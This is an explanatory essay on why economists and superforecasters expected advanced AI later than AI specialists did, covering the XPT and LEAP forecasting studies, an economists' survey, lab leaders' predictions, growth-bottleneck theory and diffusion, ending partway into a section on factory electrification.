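# Why economists and generalist forecasters expected advanced AI later than AI specialists did

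## Who expected what, and when: the gap from 2022 to 2026

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. The most debated milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches or beats skilled humans across most cognitive work. Each study words the definition differently, and the wording affects the answers considerably. For most of the period since 2020, AI specialists have given earlier dates than generalist forecasters with strong track records. Economists also have a reputation for expecting AGI late, mostly because they forecast modest effects on growth. These differences are easy to exaggerate, and they have changed a lot since 2022.

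Four groups come up throughout. The economists in the studies below are mostly academics who work on growth, technology or AI itself. Superforecasters are generalists who earned the label in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about a year. Most finished in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Domain experts are participants whom the organisers chose for their knowledge of a subject, regardless of their forecasting record. Laboratory staff work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the most capable models. The chief executives of those companies are a separate case.

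Forecasters usually state a timeline as a median year, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. For a group, researchers report the middle answer. Forecasters can also give the probability of the event by a certain date, such as 9% by 2030. Both figures are useful because a forecaster whose median is 2060 may still see a real chance of the event by 2035.

The groups also disagree about two separate things, capability and impact. The capability gap is the difference in when they expect AI systems to be able to do particular tasks. The impact gap is the difference in how large they expect AI's effects on output, productivity and jobs to be, and how soon they expect them. Somebody can expect AI to be able to do most office work by 2030 and still expect the economy to grow at its usual rate, if they think firms will be slow to adopt it or the work AI cannot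 do will hold up the rest. So a low growth forecast is weak evidence that the forecaster expects AGI late, although people often read it that way.

### The tournament of 2022

The clearest early measurement of the gap in forecasts of AI capabilities comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022. The tournament's 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or catastrophic risk in general. Most of the questions were about catastrophes, and the timing of AI advances was one topic among many.

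Participants worked through four stages, first refining their own forecasts and then debating them in teams, with prizes for well-written reasons. Forecasts about 2050 or 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts, a rule called reciprocal scoring. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had found in *Reciprocal Scoring* that forecasters working under this rule were as accurate as forecasters scored on real outcomes. But they could only test this on questions whose outcomes were known soon enough, so the result is decent evidence that the rule gets people to try, and much weaker evidence that their answers about 2060 are accurate.

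*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post by Hadshar and FRI, reports forecasts of when "advanced AI" would arrive. This was defined in the question as a single system that could reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. The median superforecaster said 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The median AI domain expert said 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100.

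In a separate question, both groups estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% by 2030 and domain experts at 9%. The figures were 20.5% and 46% by 2050, and 74.8% and 87% by 2100. Most people in both groups expected AGI this century, so they disagreed mainly about when.

Only nine AI domain experts gave a date for advanced AI and only five answered the Bostrom question, so one person's change of mind could have shifted a median noticeably. Over the tournament, the standard deviation of the domain experts' answers to the Bostrom question roughly tripled, while the superforecasters' fell by 42%. Experts of every kind taken together, 23 or 24 people, also gave 2046 for advanced AI, which is some reassurance. But they put the probability of AGI by 2030 at 3%, much closer to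 the superforecasters' estimate than to the AI specialists'.

It would also be surprising if these experts' dates matched those of AI researchers at large. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, in an account that Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes at length. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI risk, against 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed were willing to spend months debating existential risks with strangers.

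Surveys of machine-learning researchers from 2017 to 2019, which Hadshar lists, have later medians, between 2060 and 2068, but they used a harder milestone, machines that outperform humans at every task. Hadshar estimates when superforecasters would expect that milestone by feeding their forecasts of computing costs and spending into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and concludes that their date would fall after 2080. That estimate depends heavily on the model, but if it is roughly right, superforecasters expected the milestone later than both ordinary machine-learning researchers and specialists in AI risk.

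Being skilled generalists doesn't fully explain why the XPT superforecasters expected advanced AI so late. When the XPT closed, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 2028 for a weak version of AGI and 2040 for a strong one. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a small team with an excellent forecasting record, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, though it used its own definition and ChatGPT had already been out for two months.

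FRI surveyed the participants again between November 2022 and February 2023, without prizes or teamwork. This time 78 superforecasters and 23 AI domain experts answered, many more than before. FRI defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transformed the world comparably. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and domain experts gave 20%, a much smaller difference than before. FRI also asked about transformative AI, which is AI defined by its effect. Its threshold was a year in which world output exceeded its previous annual peak by more than 15%. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of this by 2070 and domain experts gave 15%.

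This looks like an early sign of the impact gap. The domain experts thought explosive growth nearly as likely as AGI, while the superforecasters thought it far less likely. But the figures are shaky. In the same survey, the domain experts gave the same growth event a 15% chance by 2070 and only a 5% chance by 2100, which is inconsistent. Many participants had probably not thought hard about growth rates.

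*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters and experts changed their views little over four months of debate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress on the AI benchmark questions that have since resolved, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more.

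### The panel that began in 2025

FRI started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and asks the same people a new set of questions every month. At launch, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people in AI policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Twenty of the industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

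FRI used the first three waves to test whether economists' forecasts differed from those of other experts. For every question on which an answer implied faster or slower progress, it compared each pair of expert categories. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about 20. Economists as a group did not predict less progress than computer scientists or industry staff. Most categories had around 70 people and disagreement within each was wide, so the test would miss a modest difference, but its results do not support the idea that economists were more sceptical than engineers.

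Superforecasters still tended to expect later progress than the experts did. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' on 69% of questions, lower on progress on 26%, and higher on 4%. One of the larger differences was over self-driving cars, which the median expert expected to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030 and the median superforecaster expected to provide 8%. Those forecasts depend as much on regulators and car fleets as on what the software can do.

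In LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute finally asked experts and superforecasters to date AGI under the same demanding definition. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that such a system exists, and then the year in which they expected this if it happened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80% for both groups. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

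Those years leave out the 20% probability that AGI does not arrive this century. With it included, the median is the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 times 0.625 is one half. For the experts, that year falls somewhere in the later 2050s, if one interpolates linearly between their figures for 2050 and 2065 and treats the group's medians as one person's forecast. This estimate is rough, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" is somewhat more confident than what they forecast.

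Superforecasters, whose forecast had been 14 years later than the experts', moved from 2060 to 2047. This understates the shift, because LEAP's AGI is almost certainly a harder milestone than the XPT's "advanced AI". On one narrower question, superforecasters even came to expect faster progress than the experts did. The question used a measure from METR, an organisation that tracks the length of software tasks AI models can complete, timed by how long a skilled human needs. Asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030.

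Some of the convergence probably comes from a change in who counts as an expert. The XPT's AI specialists were a handful of people, mostly with a background in studying catastrophic risk. LEAP's experts are a few hundred professors, economists, engineers and policy researchers, and a pool like that would likely have given later dates than the XPT's specialists in 2022. If the 2022 experts were questioned again now, they might well give earlier dates than both LEAP's experts and the superforecasters. Recruitment is less likely to explain the superforecasters' shift, since both studies recruited them on the same kind of tournament record.

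Other sources also show forecasts moving earlier. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, found that all five kinds of expert it covered had shortened their estimates in recent years. Grace and colleagues' survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in 2024, gave a median of 2047 for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks, over a decade earlier than the surveys of the late 2010s. According to Metaculus's own list of AGI questions, its forecast for the strong version of AGI had moved from 2040 to October 2032 by July 2026. Its forecast for the weak version was still 2028, as it had been in 2022, so the expected wait had fallen from six years to two.

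### The economists' survey

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026; "the FRI economists' survey" below) asked economists for their views between October 2025 and February 2026, in a form that separates the two gaps. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

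The researchers described three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that writes literature reviews like a good doctoral student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced human a day. In the moderate scenario, it does almost all such jobs up to five days long, and largely autonomous laboratory systems make rapid advances in fields such as solar cells. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days. Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match to reality. The researchers told them that the scenarios described what AI could do, whether or not anybody had adopted it, and that a capability counted only if AI could supply it as cheaply and reliably as humans.

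On average, economists gave a 38.6% chance to slow AI progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. Their combined 61% for moderate or rapid progress compares with 62% for AI experts, 55% for superforecasters and 59% for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Forecasts differed far more within each group than between economists and AI experts, who were one point apart. For example, the middle half of the AI experts gave the slow scenario anything from 16.5% to 60%.

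| Study | Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | Median year for "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 (AI domain experts) |
| XPT, 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% (AI domain experts) |
| XPT, 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% (AI domain experts) |
| Follow-up survey, 2022–23 | AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% (AI domain experts) |
| Follow-up survey, 2022–23 | World output more than 15% above its previous peak by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% (AI domain experts) |
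| Economists' survey, 2025–26 | Moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | 55% | 61% (economists), 62% (AI experts) |
| LEAP wave 8, 2026 | Median year for AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 | 2050 (all experts) |

The economists' 61% may not represent economists at large. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147, about 3%, finished the survey before filtering. It took eight hours, which economists who think AI is a passing fashion had little reason to spend. Of the 69 economists who remained, 24 worked on AI, 43 worked on growth and technology more broadly, and only two belonged to the "well-known" group of Nobel laureates and similar figures, whose scepticism newspapers tend to report. The sample was also younger and more European than the pool invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers by experience and region, with little effect on most results, but reweighting can't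 correct for differences in interest in AI, which nobody measured. The gap between economists at large and AI specialists may therefore be wider than one point.

There is no good figure from before 2025 for when economists expected AGI. Karger and colleagues reviewed previous surveys and named none that had asked economists for a date. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers. The Clark Center, which polls leading US economists, asked whether they agreed with statements about growth and unemployment over the next decade, and most were unsure how large the effects would be. So the belief that economists had longer timelines is largely inferred from their growth forecasts. The best-known example is the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output growth not accounted for by more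 labour or capital). That estimate is based on which tasks firms could profitably hand over to AI in the near term, and it includes no date for AGI. The economists surveyed in 2025 and 2026 thought moderate or rapid AI progress was more likely than not, but still expected US output to grow at about 2.5% a year.

### The laboratory leaders

The forecasts furthest from all these medians come from people who run AI companies. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in the same month that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a longer range of five to ten years from August 2025, possibly towards the lower end. Even his range ends more than a decade before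 the LEAP panel's median date. These forecasts were made in interviews and essays, with no scoring rule or fixed definition, and a chief executive who is raising money has reasons to sound confident. But they are the forecasts most people have in mind when they say AI insiders expect AGI soon. The industry staff in LEAP did not differ much from the other experts, though most of these staff work outside the leading laboratories.

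The gap is wider still on economic effects. Amodei suggested in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, and Hassabis has compared AI's coming impact to an industrial revolution ten times bigger and perhaps ten times faster. The median LEAP expert in 2025 expected the United States to have 2% more white-collar jobs in 2030. The existing trend implied 6.8%, so the panel expected AI to slow the growth of these jobs but not reverse it.

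Two questions remain, and they need different kinds of evidence. The first is mostly historical. In 2022, tournament-winning generalists forecast advanced AI for 2060, decades later than Metaculus and a few of their most successful peers did, and we need to explain both that gap and why the generalists then changed their forecasts. The second question, still open, is why a group of economists whose expectations for 2030 match the AI experts' almost to the percentage point nevertheless expect an economy much like today's. When they explained their growth forecasts in writing, some pointed to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, or to shortages of chips and power. Others expected an ageing population and trade conflict to cancel part of the gain. Several doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

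## Growth theory: steady growth and bottlenecks

Income per person in the United States has grown at close to 2% a year for well over a century, through electrification, the building of the road network and the spread of office computers. An economist who hears that AI will raise growth to 10% or 20% therefore has some reason to ask why this technology should be the exception. Wars, trade policy and baby booms all affect growth, and it would be a strange accident if their effects always cancelled out. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, this steadiness led growth economists to look for a deeper and almost fixed cause.

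One reason for the later forecasts is that many inventions raise the level of output without permanently changing its growth rate. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the example of the light bulb in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*. Output per hour grows faster than usual while a country is installing electric light. Once every building has it, growth returns to its earlier rate, but the country stays richer. They think some technologies have longer-lasting effects, and they treat generative AI's effect on innovation as an open question.

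The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that steady growth is what a long run of automation looks like. They took US data from 1950 to 2023 and had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool estimate what share of tasks machines had taken over by each date. They then calculated how much growth in total factor productivity (TFP) would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Their central estimate is 87%, and their most cautious is 57%. If they are right, growth of 2% has depended on a constant supply of newly automated tasks, and AI may simply continue that supply.

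The weak point is ChatGPT's estimates of how fast automation happened. In the central case, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. If automation really ran at half the speed ChatGPT estimated, that lower bound would fall to 0.1 points.

### Weak links

Total factor productivity in the US computer industry rose by 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017, while the average for private business as a whole since 1950 is 1.2%. Very fast progress in one industry evidently doesn't produce similar growth across the economy, partly because spending shifts. As computers get cheaper, people and firms spend a smaller share of their money on them and a larger share on things that have not become cheaper, such as childcare and building repairs. This shift, which economists call the Baumol effect, leaves most spending in the slow sectors, so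 their productivity growth largely determines that of the whole economy.

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, applied this reasoning to AI in "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2021). He argued that runaway growth depends on how readily information can substitute for conventional inputs, proposed several tests of whether the economy was heading that way, and concluded that runaway growth was not near. In "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth", Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones reached the related conclusion that whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may hold growth back. But they also found that explosive growth was possible if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

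The size of the bottleneck follows from a short calculation. Suppose output is a bundle with two parts, and AI improves one part, which takes a share s of spending, while leaving the other alone. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far buyers switch towards whichever part gets cheaper. At σ = 0 they always want the two parts in the same proportions, like left and right shoes. At σ = 1 the spending shares never change, and above 1 the cheaper part takes a growing share. Set both prices at 1 to begin with. With a constant σ, the cost of one bundle is then

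[s·p^(1−σ) + (1−s)]^(1/(1−σ))

where p is the new price of the improved part. If that part becomes A times as productive, p falls to 1/A. The same workers and machines can now make more bundles in proportion to the fall in cost, so output rises by the factor

[s·A^(σ−1) + (1−s)]^(1/(σ−1)).

If sectors with 20% of spending double their productivity (s = 0.2, A = 2), output rises by 11% at σ = 0, 13% at σ = 0.5 and 20% at σ = 2. These differences grow with further progress. At σ = 0.5 the improved sectors' share of spending drops from 20% to 15% after the first doubling, so the second doubling adds only 9% to output and the third only 7%. At σ = 2 their share rises, so the second doubling adds 33%.

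*From AI boom to economic bust*, a Korea Times op-ed by an Oxford academic, uses the same example. The writer says that manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the US and British economies and that doubling their productivity would raise output by "only 20 percent". That is the result when σ = 2, with no bottlenecks. But the writer also argues that care work and construction will hold growth back, which implies a gain closer to 13%.

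When σ is below 1, the term containing A shrinks towards zero as A grows, so output cannot rise by more than a factor of (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ)). For s = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, this limit is 1.56, a gain of 56%, even if the improved sectors become infinitely productive.

Jones and Tonetti calculate a stricter ceiling by assuming that some tasks become infinitely productive while output from all the others stays the same. Total output can then rise by at most a factor of (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)), a gain of 25% in the same example. The previous ceiling is higher by a factor of 1/(1−s) because it includes the extra output the other sectors can produce with the workers and machines that the automated sectors no longer need.

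| Share of spending automated without limit | σ = 0.5, freed resources move | σ = 0.5, other output fixed | σ = 0.3, freed resources move | σ = 0.3, other output fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | ×1.04 | ×1.02 | ×1.03 | ×1.01 |
| 20% | ×1.56 | ×1.25 | ×1.38 | ×1.10 |
| 33% (Jones and Tonetti's "all cognitive tasks") | ×2.25 | ×1.50 | ×1.78 | ×1.19 |
| 50% | ×4.00 | ×2.00 | ×2.69 | ×1.35 |
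| 80% | ×25 | ×5.00 | ×10 | ×1.99 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer the last column, and their most quoted result is that infinitely productive AI in a third of the economy would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Much of the reason the gain is so small is that the calculation leaves displaced workers idle. If they can move to other work, the gain is 78%. The gain over any given decade would probably fall between the two figures, since an accountant can retrain as a care worker, but that takes years, and workers can't replace physical capital such as power stations. Over a longer period the higher figure becomes more plausible.

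The other assumption is the value of σ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model those estimates are an upper limit on σ. They also cite the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. A σ below 1 predicts this, because an extra unit of computing is worth less as computing becomes more abundant.

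This is decent evidence about the past, but the figures come from 2024, before most of the current spending on data centres. If the share now rose and kept rising, either σ would be higher than Jones and Tonetti assume, or computers would be taking over new tasks faster than they made the old ones cheaper. Other researchers have found values of σ above 1 for some kinds of work, so 0.3 is not settled.

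Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, letting automation speed up research and research speed up automation. If machines keep improving at the pace the simulation uses for US business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The path for the next 75 years is practically identical whether all tasks are eventually automated, 3% are permanently left to people, or the share left to people is in between.

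In a second version, every machine in the economy improves as fast as computers have. Growth then passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite around 2060. This version is hard to read as a forecast because it starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate. Still, the very large gap between the two versions comes from a single assumption about how fast machines improve.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the disagreement about growth between economists and AI researchers. The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas describe the disagreement in a September 2026 essay, which OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* summarises. They contrast their own view with Dario Amodei's forecast of 10–15% growth a year, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's "30%/year and beyond", and an Anthropic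 researcher's advice to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s. Moll and Imas think double-digit growth in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, which leaves room for it in the 2040s.

### The case for explosive growth

The table also shows that the bottleneck argument is weakest when AI can do all or nearly all tasks. The ceiling rises slowly at first and then very fast, and if AI can do everything there is no ceiling. Several economists and AI forecasters have worked through that last case, including Tom Davidson in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Trammell and Korinek in their 2023 review of the growth literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. "Explosive growth" usually means growth of about 30% a year, which doubles output in under three years.

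In an ordinary economy, adding machines has diminishing returns because the number of workers is more or less fixed. If machines can do all the work, there is no fixed input, and output is proportional to the stock of machines. If output is B times that stock, people invest 20% of output, and 5% of machines wear out each year (Jones and Tonetti use the same two rates), the machine stock grows at 0.2B − 0.05. With B at 0.4, roughly where it is now, growth is 3%. If better technology doubles B, growth rises to 11%, and if B doubles again, it rises to 27%. So a steady improvement in technology, which today produces steady growth, would produce accelerating growth.

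*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year with no new technology if it concentrated on the industries it needs to reproduce itself. The estimate uses US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

The production of ideas adds a second feedback. In the models economists now mostly use, each new idea is harder to find than the last, so steady progress needs ever more research. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier estimate that research effort must grow by about 3.1% for every 1% of productivity growth. On this account, rich countries have kept up 2% growth by continually hiring more researchers. Once AI systems can do research, the number of researchers depends on the supply of computers, which grows with output. According to *Second-wave endogenous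 growth models and automation*, the same theory implies that automating research would speed up growth dramatically, because a shortage of researchers is what limits it.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weighed nine objections to the idea that AI could make growth about ten times faster than today's, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. They found that none decisively rules out such growth, but they did not confidently predict it. Epoch AI, the research group where both then worked, later built its own model. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in this model, growth could pass 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks, while growth above 30% required automating 50–70% of tasks.

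Critics mostly accept the algebra but doubt that it applies. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, Tamay Besiroglu debates Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation. Clancy worries that every model makes simplifications that are harmless in the setting it was built for, and that one of them is more likely to matter the further the model is taken from that setting. Besiroglu answered that acceleration is close to a historical norm. Growth was far faster after the Industrial Revolution than before it, and farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers did. He added that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year.

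The catch-up cases are weak precedents because those countries could copy existing technology, which a country at the frontier can't do. The long history is better evidence. Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish* gives world output growth of 0.1% a year before 1700, 0.5% from 1700 to 1820, 1.9% by the end of the nineteenth century and 2.8% in the twentieth. That is almost a thirtyfold rise, and another tenfold rise doesn't seem outlandish. But the ratio depends on guesses about growth in the Middle Ages, and a low enough guess can make it almost any size. In percentage points, growth has risen by less than three in three centuries, and reaching 30% would take a rise ten times as large. Since the record can support either side, it deserves less weight than both sides give it.

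Automated research has bottlenecks of its own. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of a discovery that requires summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI does the summarising, the speed of the research is still limited by the pipetting and by the need for ethics board approval. The essay concedes, however, that the growth literature doesn't rule out a singularity. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) similarly treats Davidson's report and Erdil and Besiroglu's paper as useful thought experiments with limited methods.

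The dispute is therefore about whether some essential tasks will stay with people, and for how long. Jones and Tonetti's candidates for such tasks are sitting up with a confused dementia patient, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. AI researchers would expect capable robots to take over some of these quickly. Others may stay with people because customers want a human to do them, and then the question is how much of their income people would spend on them.

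### The scenarios of September 2026

The paper by Korinek, Charles Jones (of the weak-links papers) and colleagues is the most useful recent attempt to represent both camps' views in one model. It comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company whose chief executive forecasts 10–15% growth, although the paper presents its views as the authors' own. The model covers 2026 to 2030, sets σ at 0.5, and lets AI affect only cognitive work. The researchers chose values for how much of the economy's work AI can affect, how widely firms use it for that work and how much it raises productivity when they do. From these values, the model calculates growth, wages and unemployment.

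| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work actually done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 120% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

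Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios and say they are not predictions. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of work and that firms use it for a tenth of that, so AI does about 1.4% of the economy's work. That share would have to double roughly every nine or ten months until 2030 to match the extreme scenario, and triple over the same period to match the modest one.

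The model has weak links and no self-reinforcing research boom, but its growth still reaches 15% because most of a large one-off gain in output arrives within about two years. Korinek and colleagues say the model cannot generate a singularity, and even in the extreme case AI's help with research adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030. The bottleneck formula helps to explain the size of the gain. Labour earns 60% of income in the model, so doing 30% of the work with AI covers 18% of spending. With s = 0.18, A = 2.2 and σ = 0.5, the formula gives a 13% rise in output, almost exactly the model's productivity gain. Most of the rest of the 32% gain comes from investment, because higher returns attract 56% more capital than there would otherwise be.

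The extreme scenario is therefore compatible with everything the weak-links economists believe about σ. It requires very fast progress and very fast adoption, and the reasons to doubt fast adoption are separate from the bottleneck argument. The model also leaves out some things that would increase AI's effects, such as robots, and Korinek and colleagues call its research effects a likely lower bound. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity are moving. That may be optimistic, since almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

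### What the theory implies for dates

The bottleneck formula takes the capability, A, as given and works out what follows, so it can't be used to predict when A will reach any particular value. Korinek and colleagues' model likewise starts from an assumed path for capabilities. An economist could therefore accept every claim in this section about weak links and expect AGI in 2028, or reject them all and expect it in 2070. Erdil comes close to the second position. He helped write the best-known defence of explosive growth, yet *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* quotes him arguing that powerful AI is still decades away.

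The economists most responsible for the weak-links argument seem to have treated how fast AI will advance and how much it will raise growth as separate questions. Charles Jones published "AI and Our Economic Future" in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he readily accepts that capabilities have grown very fast and will continue to, but doubts how much this will add to growth in the medium term. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to one of his talks by someone who expects faster growth, credits him with taking the prospect of powerful AI soon seriously, "unlike many economists".

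The FRI economists' survey supports the same conclusion with a larger group. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among their experts over AI's economic effects came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from beliefs about how fast AI would progress.

Growth theory can legitimately affect a timeline. If the milestone is transformative AI, which people define by its economic effect, bottlenecks delay it directly. They also matter for forecasts of early AGI that rely on AI systems speeding up AI research, because that research is also a chain of tasks. If it needs experiments that take weeks on scarce chips, automating the coding will speed it up by less than a simple count of automated tasks suggests. Laboratories also need revenue or patient investors to pay for larger models, so small economic effects could slow later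 progress. But none of these arguments is a reason to think that AI systems will be bad at particular tasks in 2030.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks economists do carry the one question over to the other, and he blames their training. He argues that they learn one set of intuitions about labour and another about capital, and that AGI, which he describes as a new intelligent species, fits neither. If they treat AGI as capital, it looks like one more tool that makes workers more productive, and if they treat it as labour, it looks like a large influx of new workers who must push wages down.

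Byrnes points out that human population growth has done neither of these things. More people want more goods, but they also make more, and most goods get cheaper as producers gain practice and scale. He thinks economists should expect the same from a growing population of AGIs, but that many reject this conclusion by reflex because automation has never worked that way.

Some of the economists who replied to Byrnes agreed. One professor said his colleagues usually assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool that people use. He proposed dividing the economy into physical work and information processing, whether done by people or machines, instead of labour and capital. Another commenter objected that economics already has the concept of human capital, so the fault lay with particular economists, not the discipline. Byrnes partly agreed, since his complaint was about habits of mind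 rather than formal models. Jones and Tonetti's model supports that distinction, because in its full-automation case machines replace people in every task and growth explodes.

Another objection, which Byrnes and a critic debated without settling, was that machines don't buy things, so an economy of AGIs would lack final demand. Byrnes answered that people already spend fortunes on rockets and cancer research as well as on films and cars, and AGIs could spend on projects like these. His critic replied that people can safely spend their own money on such projects without expecting a return, but the economy would collapse if big companies whose investors expect profits spent all their money on rockets.

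The most important reply was that economists, like most academics, are sceptical about superintelligence arriving in the next decade or so, and that learning economics has nothing to do with it. Byrnes didn't think the date was the real issue. He argued that anyone who truly expected superintelligence within 50 years would organise much of their thinking around it, and few academics do. He also didn't consider economists worse than computer scientists or neuroscientists on this point, which weakens the idea that economics training is the cause.

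The FRI economists' survey is the closest thing to a direct test. Economists and AI experts gave nearly identical capability forecasts in it, which is evidence against his view, though the colleagues his supporters were complaining about probably didn't take part.

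## Diffusion: why a capability may take decades to matter

The economists in the FRI survey most often said they paired fast AI progress with ordinary growth because AI would spread slowly and unevenly. The ranking of reasons is approximate because Karger and colleagues used language models to help sort and count them, with some checking by hand.

The same survey's forecasts of the share of working hours in which people would use generative AI also fit the idea of slow diffusion. The median economist expected the share to rise from about 3% in 2024 to 10% in 2030 and 40% in 2050, or to 24% and 62% in the rapid scenario. For 2050 in that scenario, AI experts gave 60% and superforecasters only 33%. The question is a little ambiguous, since a job that AI does alone involves no human hours to assist. Even so, the superforecasters seem to doubt the spread of AI more than the economists do.

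People who defend the late forecasts say it was right to forecast when people would use AI and notice the results, because a capability in a laboratory changes nobody's job or income until firms put it to work. This defence covers the growth forecasts and the superforecasters' low forecast for self-driving taxis, but not their 2060 date for "advanced AI" in the XPT, because that question only required one such system to exist.

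### What held up electricity

The usual historical example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Edison's first central power stations opened in 1881 and 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half.

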